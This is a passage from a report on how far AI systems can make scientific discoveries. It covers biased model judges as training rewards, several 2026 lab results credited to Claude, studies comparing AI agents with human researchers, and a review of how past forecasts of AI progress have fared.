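The noise means that learning takes about 40 times the resources, but delay can make it impossible. A computer could produce and judge those ideas in days. If each verdict took ten years, 50 rounds like those of Yuksekgonul and colleagues would take 500 years. An unreliable judge available now is therefore much more useful for training than a perfect one that takes ten years, as long as the unreliable judge's errors are independent.

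Now suppose that the judge also dislikes unorthodox ideas. The average score of $n$ ideas of one kind is roughly

$$\bar{s} = v + b + \text{noise},$$

where $v$ is the score they would get from a judge that treated every kind of idea alike, and $b$ is an error that affects all of them in the same way. The noise shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, but $b$ stays the same however many ideas the judge scores. Say the judge approves only 30 percent of good unorthodox ideas, while it still approves 40 percent of bad conventional ones. After 100 ideas of each kind, there is about a 93 percent chance that the bad ideas lead. After 1,000 it is practically certain, so more data only makes the wrong conclusion more secure.

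An accuracy test would hardly detect this bias. If one idea in 100 is both good and unorthodox, the bias lowers the judge's overall accuracy from 60 to 59.7 percent. Figures such as Tong and colleagues' 82.7 percent are therefore very little evidence of how a judge treats the rare idea that matters most. Asking the same model 64 times doesn't remove the bias, since every copy shares it.

Judges with different tastes might help, because they would be less likely to all reject the same idea. *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (2026) focuses on the taste of individual scientists rather than that of a whole community. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) includes a prompt that asks an AI agent to adopt a leading scientist's research taste and keep it after the next failed experiment. Its example is Geoffrey Hinton, who worked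 on deep learning for years before it was widely recognised. Such variety would save more unorthodox ideas from rejection, but there would still have to be a way to identify the good ones.

### What each substitute can reward

On this evidence, the four substitutes could plausibly reward the following grades of breakthrough.

| Substitute | Known-method solution | New-method solution | New question | Conceptual leap |
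|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model judge of answers and proofs | Yes | Yes, if the judge can follow the argument | No | Only its consequences for existing questions |
| Written criteria | Yes | If the criteria don't prescribe the method | No | If someone already knows what the new theory must achieve |
| Learned scientific taste | Weakly, since it doesn't check correctness | Weakly | Yes, if the field would soon welcome it | Unlikely, and it may penalise the leap |
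| Experiment or simulation | Yes | Yes, by any route that improves the score | No | If the leap improves something already measured |

The case for new methods is fairly strong, because a proof can be sound, or a program faster, without resembling earlier ones. A measurement has an advantage over a model judge here, since the judge may reject an unfamiliar argument that it can't follow.

For conceptual leaps, much depends on who chooses the test. The tests that general relativity eventually passed could have served as written criteria, but writing them in 1907 would have required much of Einstein's insight into what was wrong with the existing theory. Once a person has supplied that insight, the rest looks more like a very hard problem with a known goal, the kind of problem on which these rewards work best.

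Learned taste is the only one of the four that might choose the goal itself. A fair test would need a judge trained only on text from before a certain date, so that its training data included nothing about how later science turned out. Researchers could then have it score a mix of papers published just after that date, some ignored at the time but later admired by scientists, and others popular at the time that led nowhere. If the neglected papers scored higher, the main objection to learned taste would be much weaker.

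## How far current systems get in the empirical sciences

Yuksekgonul and colleagues could score 25,600 attempts for about $500 because a computer did all the checking. In biology, chemistry and physics, someone usually has to run an experiment to check an attempt. Before AlphaFold, finding the structure of a single protein in the laboratory could take years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to Kohli.

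Harris (2025), in *The pros and cons of reinforcement learning in physical science*, reports a panel discussion of this problem at a meeting in Heidelberg. Kyle Cranmer, a particle physicist, expected reinforcement learning to work well where experiments are fast and nearly free, as they are in Go. With real equipment, every trial takes time and money, and some mistakes are far more expensive. At CERN's Large Hadron Collider, a person controls the magnets that keep the protons on course. A program could in principle learn the job by trial and error, but one bad mistake would send the protons into a wall and melt the beam pipe. David Silver, also on the panel, agreed that reinforcement learning should be used where mistakes have small consequences.

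Experiments also give wrong results. Suppose an AI system proposes 1,000 hypotheses, of which 10 are true, and each experiment has an 80 percent chance of confirming a true hypothesis and a 5 percent chance of confirming a false one. Testing all 1,000 would confirm about 8 true hypotheses and 50 false ones, so only about one in seven confirmed hypotheses would be true. Retesting the confirmed hypotheses would raise that share to about 72 percent, at further cost. If the system chose better hypotheses, so that 100 of the 1,000 were true, the first round alone would give 64 percent. Good intuition is therefore especially valuable in a laboratory, but it is also harder for a model to acquire there because experiments are slow and noisy.

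Kohli's account of AlphaFold shows that AI is best suited to scientific problems like protein folding, which offered an enormous number of possible structures to search, a clear measure of success and decades of experimental data to learn from. The materials model GNoME had similar advantages. It learned from 48,000 known stable materials, proposed 2.2 million new ones and predicted that 380,000 of them would be stable. Kohli estimates that this was equivalent to 800 years of scientific progress, but says the most promising candidates still need laboratory tests. At one a day, making and testing all 380,000 would take more than 1,000 years.

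In other fields it isn't clear what a better theory would have to explain. Particle physics already has theories that predict some quantities to several decimal places, so Cranmer didn't think a replacement would be an easy target for AI. There is little error left to guide the search, and Zahavy made the same point about gravity in Einstein's time. Cranmer thought atmospheric flow was more promising because it has patterns that nobody can describe from first principles.

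### The enzyme system announced in September 2026

Anthropic set up a biology laboratory in 2026 and announced its first result on 23 September. According to Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), Claude discovered the enzyme system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is a bacterial defence against viruses that scientists turned into a tool for editing genes. Biologists first noticed it as an unusual repeating pattern in bacterial DNA.

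The search concerned reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues explain in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* why they gave the task to a language model. Ordinary software sorts genes by features its programmers chose in advance, so it misses any oddity they didn't anticipate. An expert looking at the DNA might notice the oddity, but nobody can look through a database of 1.9 billion clusters of related proteins.

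Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that about 950 Claude agents, working for 21 hours, found more than 200,000 genes for this type of enzyme and chose 20 for a closer look. One agent noticed a series of repeating DNA units, each about 200 letters long, beside one such gene and a gene for an unknown protein. Anthropic named the system ART.

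If every agent ran throughout, the search took about 20,000 agent-hours, or more than two years for a single agent. Anthropic estimates that an experienced scientist would have needed weeks or months. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that the agents' main advantage was working in parallel.

People chose the family of enzymes, wrote the instructions and did all the laboratory work. Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* (2026) describes two checks. The team reanalyzed data that other researchers had published in 2022 from an experiment on virus-infected bacteria, and found that the repeats produce many small RNA molecules. They then put the repeats into *E. coli*, which also produced small RNA molecules. The team has not shown that the enzyme works or that it uses these molecules, and nobody knows what the system is for.

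Days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his group had already found the same thing. In The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, he says he first came across the enzymes in 2022, and that his group used the same published experiment to identify the associated RNA molecules more than a year before Anthropic's announcement. The group had not published its findings. In Sabah's *Yapay zekadan "çalıntı bilimsel keşif" iddiası* (2026), he says both groups found the same genes in the same viruses, not just similar families of proteins.

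Mestre had also used Claude heavily in his research. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that his team had been sharing its work with the model. He had uploaded drafts of his dissertation, and software extensions gave Claude access to some of his files and messages. Anthropic replied that it didn't train Claude on users' conversations, that its biologists had no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART.

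Mestre sees two possible explanations, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. The model's training data may have included information about his work, though he says he can't demonstrate this. He thinks it more plausible that people guided the search more than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests. He told the news agency Anadolu, in the interview that Sabah carried, that the instructions covered a narrow problem and that experts had already prepared the data. The biologist Ilya Finkelstein similarly noted that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists and that the lead author came from the laboratory of Jennifer Doudna, who shared the Nobel Prize for CRISPR.

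Yoon and colleagues have some evidence that Claude noticed the pattern for itself. The session records show it examining the DNA directly and recognising the repeats, and the researchers found signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. This makes it unlikely that Claude simply recited a description of the system, though something in its training could still have made this pattern seem more interesting than thousands of others.

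Even if the search was fully independent, Claude found something that a few people had known about for years. Mestre's account also makes it more likely that the pattern is real and worth studying. On this report's scale, the finding comes closest to a new question, namely what ART does, because it doesn't answer an old one. Claude had to judge that the pattern was interesting with no quick way to check, which is the kind of judgement the optimists hope for. But Claude had a famous precedent, because unusual repeats had led biologists to CRISPR.

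### Proteins, vaults, viruses and mice

Anthropic's strongest laboratory result concerns binders, proteins that attach to a chosen target and can be the basis for drugs. *Claude accelerates protein design* reports that two Anthropic models tried to design binders for 15 targets and succeeded for 14. At least four of the binders matched or exceeded the tightest binding previously reported for their targets. Two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made and tested the proteins, but Anthropic reported the results itself, as The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* notes.

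Binder design has most of the features that Kohli lists, including a clear measure of success. The results are good evidence that a general language model can use known methods to produce solutions that work outside a computer. A protein that binds its target is still far from being a medicine.

In November Anthropic announced a second discovery from a database search, described in Qubit's *Az Anthropic mesterséges intelligenciája nekilátott megfejteni a sejtek egyik legnagyobb rejtélyét* (2026). Vaults are hollow, barrel-shaped particles that biologists discovered in rat cells in 1986. A human cell can contain thousands of them, and nobody knows why, though there are about a dozen theories. With Claude's help, the company's researchers searched 15 billion proteins and found relatives of the main vault protein in bacteria, in single-celled organisms called archaea, and in viruses that infect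 bacteria.

The researchers put genes for the candidates into *E. coli*. Fifteen of these yielded proteins they could purify, and seven of those proteins assembled into vault-like particles. The team also worked out the structure of one from a virus, which has 96 copies of the protein, compared with 78 in a human vault. Edward Marcotte, a biochemist at the University of Texas, was not surprised by the search results, because there were hints of such proteins in earlier work. He thought the real advance was the laboratory proof that the particles form. Leonard Rome, who discovered vaults and advises the project, said it was hard to tell how much credit belonged to Claude and how much to the company's money.

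The credit is easier to assign in a study of ΦX174, a virus that infects *E. coli* and has only 5,386 letters of DNA. *Собрать и объяснить* (Троицкий вариант — Наука, 2026) reports that a generative model proposed changes to the whole genome, and that researchers tested almost 300 of its designs. Sixteen produced working viruses, which is impressive because the virus's genes overlap, so one changed letter can affect two proteins. The model learned from DNA sequences, so like AlphaFold it falls outside current methods as defined here. The result still shows that laboratory testing can rule out about 95 percent of the designs a good model proposes.

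Such tests can be hard to interpret, and the clearest example is from Mithril Medicine, a one-person company that Anthropic bought in July. Its founder, Cody Tranbarger, used Claude to coordinate work on muscular dystrophy across 11 outside laboratories. Infobae's *Anthropic entra a la medicina* (2026) reports that seven mice treated with an antibody had nearly twice the grip strength of four untreated mice. But the researchers chose which mice to treat by litter instead of at random. They also tested the treated mice between 126 and 161 days after the others, and the colony had moved between the tests. The antibody may well have helped, but the litter, the timing or the move could also explain part of the difference.

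Claude's contribution in this case was mostly organisational. For example, it summarised a 341-page production report in under eight minutes. It also made mistakes, and at least three reached outside laboratories in emails that people had edited and sent. Two of these mistakes went unnoticed for more than four days, whereas in mathematics Lean would reject an invalid step at once.

Kohli reports promising laboratory tests of hypotheses from Google's Co-Scientist about existing drugs, treatment targets and antibiotic resistance. He doesn't say how many hypotheses failed, so the results can't show how good the system's judgement is.

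All of these cases except the virus designs involve a general language model working with people. These models have contributed useful designs and found real patterns, but none of the confirmed findings is a conceptual leap. Finkelstein thinks AI is good at finding a needle in a haystack, rather than at making an "imaginative breakthrough".

### Agents and researchers on the same questions

Companies choose which discoveries to announce, so giving the same problems to AI agents and human researchers is a fairer test. In the talk reported by Air Street Press, Raileanu described comparisons in which the agents improve quickly at first and then stall, while human experts keep improving. She thinks agents are good at varying and combining known methods but weak at exploring unfamiliar ones. The report gives no figures and doesn't identify the study.

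The pattern matches the results of RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning problems that Wijk and colleagues built to compare agents with experts under time limits. With two hours for each problem, the best agents of late 2024 scored four times as high as the experts. With 32 hours, the experts scored twice as high as the best agent. Those agents are now two years old, so the figures are weak evidence of how long a current agent could keep improving. The problems also came with a score to raise, which much research lacks.

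Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested AI agents on research tasks without a score. They used two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public, so an agent could not look up the answers. An agent received each paper's research question without any hint about how to answer it. It had six days, $3,000 to spend on Claude Opus 4.8, and access to powerful chips for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers, and had already spent months on the questions, then reviewed the agents' work.

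One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when TabPFN, a model for tables of data, is receiving data unlike the kind it was built to handle. The authors rejected both papers.

| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
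| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 | 1 out of 6 |

The agents handled the engineering well. They debugged their own computers, ran hundreds of experiments and searched the literature without help. Nearly all the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck in errors. The agents' initial ideas were also sensible and similar to those of the human authors. The highest score either paper received was for originality.

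The agents gave up on those ideas too soon. They started with their most ambitious hypothesis, tested it on a small or artificial dataset, and dropped it when the result was negative. If a quick experiment has only a 30 percent chance of detecting a real effect, an agent that drops a hypothesis after one negative result will discard 70 percent of the true ones. The Personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their language-model budget unspent.

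In Patel's examples of Prout and Vulcan, the difficulty was also in judging how much contrary evidence should be enough to abandon an idea. The agents in this study tended to give up too soon, as Claude did with the Riemann hypothesis in August until Sumner asked it to try again.

The agents could at least recognise that their papers were weak. They could ask another copy of the model to review a draft, and in fifteen rounds of revision it never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the same objections as the human experts. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims rather than trying a different approach. If a model judges research better than it does research, its reviews could provide a reward for training. Kirgis and colleagues are cautious about this, since both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

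The study is limited because it covers only two questions from one field, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. But their comments suggest that bias doesn't explain the rejections. One reviewer, Viet Nguyen, objected that the agent had tested a few signals inside the TabPFN model and concluded that no useful signal existed, which is a mistake whether or not the reviewer was biased.

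Kirgis and colleagues repeated the experiment on one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from another company, and found nearly all the same failures. This answers the objection that one model or its software was to blame, but not that all the models of mid-2026 were too weak. Stronger models have come out since, and the mathematical results of the autumn suggest that progress has been fast. Kirgis and colleagues planned further tests with newer models.

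Newer models may well do much better. Persistence seems trainable, because a model can learn from problems where the tenth approach works after nine have failed. Judging when an experiment is convincing may be harder to train with the methods behind the mathematical proofs. In a task with a verifiable reward, the grader determines when the task is finished, so the model gets little practice in judging that for itself. A better model may also need fewer experiments, but each one will still take as long as before.

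### What a model of planetary orbits had learned

A system can make excellent predictions without finding the concept behind them. Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested this with the law of gravity in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They trained a transformer, the kind of neural network used in language models, to predict the positions of planets in simulated solar systems, and its predictions were very accurate.

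To see why this doesn't require Newton's law, take a planet in a circular orbit around a star, and measure its position $x_t$ from the star at equal intervals $\Delta t$. If the planet turns through an angle $\omega$ per unit of time, its next position is exactly

$$x_{t+1} = 2\cos(\omega\,\Delta t)\,x_t - x_{t-1}.$$

The only unknown is $2\cos(\omega\,\Delta t)$, which a program can calculate from three earlier positions. It can then predict the orbit indefinitely without any concept of force or mass. Newton's law adds a connection between the planets. For a star of mass $M$ and planets much lighter than it, each at its own distance $r$,

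$$\omega^2 r^3 = GM,$$

so $\omega^2 r^3$ is the same for every planet around that star. A program that works out $\omega$ separately for each planet never needs to notice this. Real orbits are ellipses and need a more complicated rule, but a predictor can still do without the idea of force.

Vafa and colleagues therefore gave the trained model a new task, predicting the gravitational force on a planet, and trained it further on a small number of examples. A model that had organised what it knew around Newton's law should have learned this easily, but it did badly. The researchers also used a program that searches for a simple formula to match a set of numbers. The program fitted the model's predicted forces with formulas that looked nothing like Newton's law and that differed between groups of solar systems. The model seemed to rely on rules of thumb that worked only for particular cases.

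The researchers also gave leading language models of 2025 some of the forces and asked for the rest. The models' answers again implied wrong laws, even though Newton's law must have appeared many times in their training data.

The orbit experiment is good evidence that training on prediction alone need not produce the right concept. It is much weaker evidence about reinforcement learning, because the transformer had no reward for finding a simple law, no chance to reason at length and no tools. A language model of late 2026 could write a program to search for the formula, and such a program can recover Newton's law from the masses, distances and forces. But people would have supplied the concept of force, so success would be little evidence that the model could have thought of it.

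### Training a model on the past

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed a more direct test, which is to train a model only on texts from before general relativity and see whether it could find the theory. The model could not repeat Einstein's answer, because it would never have read it. A clear success would refute Zahavy, but no experiment of this type has yet been conclusive.

The cutoff date would largely determine what the test measured. With a cutoff at the end of 1914, the training data would include Einstein's falling man, the equivalence principle and his nearly correct work with Grossmann. The model would only have to correct the equations, which Zahavy thinks current models could plausibly do. With a cutoff in 1906, the data would include special relativity but not the equivalence principle, so the model would have to make that conceptual leap itself.

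The wording of the question matters too. Asking whether gravity might be the curvature of spacetime would give the answer away, and even asking for a theory that covers accelerated observers would supply the aim that Einstein had to choose for himself. The texts would also need careful checking, because a later preface or a misdated book could reveal the theory. Mestre's dispute with Anthropic shows how hard it can be to establish what a model has been exposed to, even when the work is unpublished.

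Researchers would also have to avoid helping the model with the search. If it produced 10,000 theories of gravity, a physicist today could pick out the one that resembled Einstein's, but nobody could have done that in 1906. For the result to count as a discovery, the model itself would have to choose the theory and explain why it deserved attention, or propose a test that distinguished it from the others.

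A failure would be harder to interpret than a success. Far less text survives from before 1907 than companies use to train their best models, so a model trained only on that text would probably be weaker in every way. Reinforcement learning could make up some of the difference, since the model could practise on mathematics problems that don't mention modern physics. But if it still failed, the reason could be either a lack of imagination or too little training text.

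The result of testing a single theory would also depend heavily on luck. Einstein's contemporaries were capable physicists who had read much the same papers, and most of them didn't find general relativity. A more informative test would use many discoveries of different sizes, with several cutoff dates, and count how many the model made. If it made most of the discoveries that needed only known methods and none that needed a conceptual leap, that would be much stronger evidence for the sceptics' view than one failure to match Einstein.

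## How forecasts of AI discoveries have fared

Nobody has yet run that test on past discoveries, but people have been making forecasts about AI with specific deadlines for years, and some of those deadlines have passed. Tetlock and Karger (2025) complain in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that public argument rarely produces forecasts precise enough to check. Through this panel, known as LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute regularly questions more than 300 experts, as well as superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments. Other forecasts in the table come from Metaculus and Manifold, websites where anyone can make predictions.

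| Event | Forecast | When made | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wins gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | Paul Christiano under 8%, Eliezer Yudkowsky over 16% | November 2021 | Yes, July 2025 |
| The same | Superforecasters 2.3%, experts 8.6% | 2022 | Yes, July 2025 |
| AI solves a Millennium Prize Problem before July 2025 | Metaculus 1% | By November 2024 | No |
| Google DeepMind and a team of mathematicians solve one within 18 months | Demis Hassabis, no probability | January 2025 | No, but OpenAI announced a proof in September 2026 |
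| AI solves one before 2030 | Manifold 31% | By July 2025 | Proofs in September and November 2026 |
| AI solves one or substantially assists | LEAP experts 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 | August–September 2025 | Same proofs, not yet officially accepted |
| Best score on hard LiveCodeBench Pro programming problems in 2026 | LEAP experts 14% | November–December 2025 | At least 33% |
| Longest software task that AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | LEAP experts 3.4 hours | April–May 2026 | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
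| People and AI together prove the Riemann hypothesis | Terence Tao, possibly by 2050 | October 2026 | November 2026 |

### The Olympiad gold medal

In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved five of that year's six Olympiad problems within the contestants' time limit. Its score of 35 out of 42 was enough for gold. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer and harder tasks*, prediction markets had put the chance of an AI gold that year below 20 percent. A month before the announcement, Tao had said that such problems were too hard for AI to solve in real time.

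Tao doubted that a model could get the practice it needed on long proofs, because "you can't hire enough humans to grade those". OpenAI credited general advances in reinforcement learning and said it had not trained the model specifically for the Olympiad, but it didn't explain how it had graded the model's practice. Tao was right that people couldn't do all the grading, but DeepSeekMath-V2 showed later that year that a model can learn to grade proofs at this level.

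The markets' low figure may partly reflect their rules, since someone who fully expected an AI to win gold could still have bet against it on the strictest market. Struct lists one market that would pay out only if either of two official challenges confirmed the win. According to Christiano's account of his bet, one of these challenges required the AI to be open-source before the contest began, which ruled out OpenAI's model. The last trades in that market priced "Yes" at a tenth of a cent. Metaculus' *In what year will the XTX AI International Math Olympiad main prize* (2023) gave 2025 a 17 percent chance, but that prize also had its own conditions. Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad (IMO) 2025?* accepted any AI that kept to the time limits, and a copy from before the result shows it at 52 percent.

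The early forecasts are harder to excuse. The superforecasters gave their 2.3 percent estimate in a 2022 tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute reviewed in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had made a public prediction against Yudkowsky, who has warned about advanced AI for decades. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano wrote that losing might raise his estimate of the chance of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 to 40 percent. Yudkowsky had given 16 percent and Christiano 8, so by the usual rule for updating on evidence, someone who had trusted them equally should now trust Yudkowsky twice as much. Christiano thought this too strong for one result that neither man had studied closely.

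Forecasters in 2025 also had much more evidence than those in 2021. Google's system had already solved four of the six problems at the previous Olympiad, as Epoch AI noted in *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?*

### The Millennium Prize Problems

LEAP asked experts for the probability that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium problem, and its *Wave 2* (2025) records why they disagreed. Those who gave high probabilities often pointed out that mathematics can be checked. Those who gave low ones said that the problems needed "deep conceptual breakthroughs" and that current AI could only apply known techniques. One of them cited the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, who had said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about these problems.

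OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof less than a year after the survey closed. The proof is strong evidence against the low forecasts but weaker evidence against the reason for them, because OpenAI's agents followed a strategy that human mathematicians had already developed. The pessimists had misjudged what the problem required, which is hard to tell in advance, as the search for Vulcan showed. The uncertainty lasted almost until the announcement. In June 2026, Howlett (2026) reported in *The million-dollar race to 'blow up' math's hardest equations* that new results suggested "a more human path forward".

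The Riemann hypothesis result is harder for pessimists to explain away than the earlier ones. Tao had said that a proof would need new mathematics or a new connection between fields. Until recently, some forecasters expected the problem to last until 2035, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*, and Tao had suggested a month earlier that people and AI might solve it by 2050. Yudkowsky, whom thezvi quotes, argues that after the earlier results one could still suspect that AI was solving whichever famous problems happened to suit it. People had named the Riemann hypothesis as a warning sign long in advance, so that explanation is now less plausible.

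In January 2025, Hassabis said that DeepMind and a team of mathematicians were "close to solving" a Millennium problem, within a year or a year and a half. Press reports later identified it as Navier–Stokes. The longer deadline passed in July 2026. Understanding AI's *OpenAI spent millions to solve this famous math problem* describes OpenAI's September proof as the first time anyone had used an AI model to solve one of these problems. Hassabis's forecast was wrong about DeepMind but only two months early for the field as a whole. LEAP's median expert, by contrast, had given a 10 percent chance of success by 2027.

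Even so, that 10 percent may point to the correct answer when the question closes. The superforecaster Dan Mayland explains in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* that a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Institute accepts the solution, at least two years after publication. Even if a journal had published OpenAI's proof on the day it was announced, the institute could not accept it before September 2028. For this reason, Mayland gave 2 percent for 2027. He gave 40 percent for 2030 and 80 percent for 2040. The institute took seven years to recognise the only earlier solution, and a similar delay now would make the answer for 2030 "No" as well.

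Other forecasts have similar complications. In June 2026, the 17 forecasters on Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) gave a median date of December 2035. The question requires that the AI work independently and that the result appear in a peer-reviewed journal, and Alpöge's work with Claude would not qualify as independent. The Metaculus user isinlor (2020) asked more simply whether AI would solve the next Millennium problem, and the forecast in November 2025 was 38 percent.

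Some doubters were right. *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, a question by the users clearthis and Caracoa with a deadline of July 2025, stood at 1 percent, and no AI solved one in that time. Readers who look back only at the forecasts for 2026 will miss cases like this. Manifold's *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?* was at 31 percent by July 2025, so the event surprised its traders, but not extraordinarily.

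### Benchmarks that fell early

Test scores rose most on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems whose final answers a program can check. When Epoch AI launched it in July 2025, the best score was about 5 percent. AIgazine reports that 23 percent of LEAP's experts expected AI to solve the FrontierMath benchmark by 2030. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on Tier 4 in September 2026 and that Epoch declared the tier saturated.

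The two scores aren't quite comparable because Epoch had revised the test in June 2026, correcting errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems and reducing Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. Some correct answers may have been marked wrong before the revision because the stored answers were wrong, which would have lowered the early score. That could explain only part of a rise of more than 90 points.

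LEAP's experts were also too cautious about programming. They expected the best score on the hard LiveCodeBench Pro problems to reach 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey. According to a reader's comment there, that was five problems out of 15, two more than earlier models had solved between them. The forecast was nearly five years too slow, but a couple of problems accounted for much of the gap between the forecast and the result.

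### The pace of "AI 2027"

In 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems automate AI research and progress becomes explosive in 2027. One of its charts forecast the length of software tasks that AI could complete alone, measured by how long they would take a person. The chart implied that by late 2026 AI would be doing tasks that take people months.

That was too fast, according to Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which uses data on real work at OpenAI and Google. By his adjusted figures, AI succeeds 80 percent of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. He concludes that the chart was more than 100 times too high.

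The comparison is somewhat unfair because the chart used the scale of METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR times programmers who don't know the project, and an expert who does can be up to ten times as fast. Even after adjusting for a full tenfold difference, the chart is more than ten times too high. Naam also cites a much more generous estimate by Benjamin Todd, extrapolated from test scores, that the best models can handle tasks of 30 to 40 hours, but even that is about a week of work rather than months.

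Yet the team behind *AI 2027* now thinks AI progress is ahead of the scenario on another measure. After studying Anthropic for 11 weeks, METR estimated that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) ("Former OpenAI researcher changes his forecast"). METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the extra speed by October 2026. Eighty percent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that this is five months ahead of the scenario.

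Both findings could be right, because a company can speed up its research by giving AI many short tasks even if AI can't complete a long one alone. But the 1.7 estimate is uncertain. METR's confidence interval for the total speed-up runs from 1.5 to 2.8, and different assumptions about how hard the test questions are give a range from 1.1 to 2.9. At 1.1, AI's share would be worth only 8 percent. The index behind the estimate mostly combines tests with clear goals and checkable results. The public version of METR's report also omits the evidence that a change in the growth of training compute wasn't the cause. Naam adds that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute much of the acceleration to higher spending and other inputs.

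The forecasters' own dates have moved both earlier and later. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), published in August, changed little. Even the most aggressive version of the group's model then gave less than a 4 percent chance that AI would be speeding up progress 1.7 times by November. If METR is right, the group underestimated AI's overall effect on progress after overestimating how quickly task lengths would grow.

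### Forecasts still open

Lifland and colleagues have made the most aggressive open forecast. They now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. By superhuman, they mean that a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human team without AI. The forecast assumes that METR's estimate is roughly right, that companies don't deliberately slow down, and that success on many short tasks will lead to success on whole research projects.

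OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), the company says that by its own measurements it already has an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities. Meeting the target therefore depends on AI learning to choose questions and judge unclear results, the tasks AI did worst in Kirgis and colleagues' tests. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that leading agents score below 20 percent on tests of replicating a whole paper, though newer models may do better.

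Exame reported in September 2026 on a paper by more than 20 researchers which says that, on some tentative extrapolations, AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. These extrapolations assume that the length of tasks AI can complete will keep growing, and that this growth will carry over from tests to real projects. Naam's data are evidence against the second assumption.

The best-known forecast for biology is Dario Amodei's prediction, in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, that powerful AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten years. That period begins only when such AI exists, so the forecast has no fixed deadline. It also depends on laboratories and clinical trials keeping up with a tenfold increase in the rate of discovery.

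LEAP's experts expect much slower progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gives an 80 percent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Together, the experts' figures imply about a 40 percent chance by 2050. To qualify, an AI must outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, so one that proved theorems better than anyone could still fall short.

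These answers date from April and May 2026, before any of the autumn's proofs. According to Inc. Russia, the UK's AI Security Institute wrote to the British prime minister on 30 November, warning that AI could substantially speed up AI development in 2027. The institute said it doesn't know when this speed-up will happen or how large it will be. It added that shortages of computing power and data, and AI's difficulty in interpreting ambiguous results, could limit the speed-up.

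### Taking a forecast apart

The entries below compare these forecasts by the level of breakthrough each one needs, whether a quick grader exists, how long one check takes, and how much of the work the grader covers. They are rough judgements based on the evidence in earlier sections.

| Forecast | Grade | Quick grader | Time for one check | Work the grader covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI proves a famous conjecture | Known or new method | Lean | Seconds to a day | Nearly all of it |
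| AI automates AI research | Mostly known and new methods | Tests and benchmark scores | Minutes to weeks | Coding and tuning, but not the choice of question |
| AI designs an approved drug | Often a known method | Laboratory binding tests | Days or weeks, then years of trials | Early design only |
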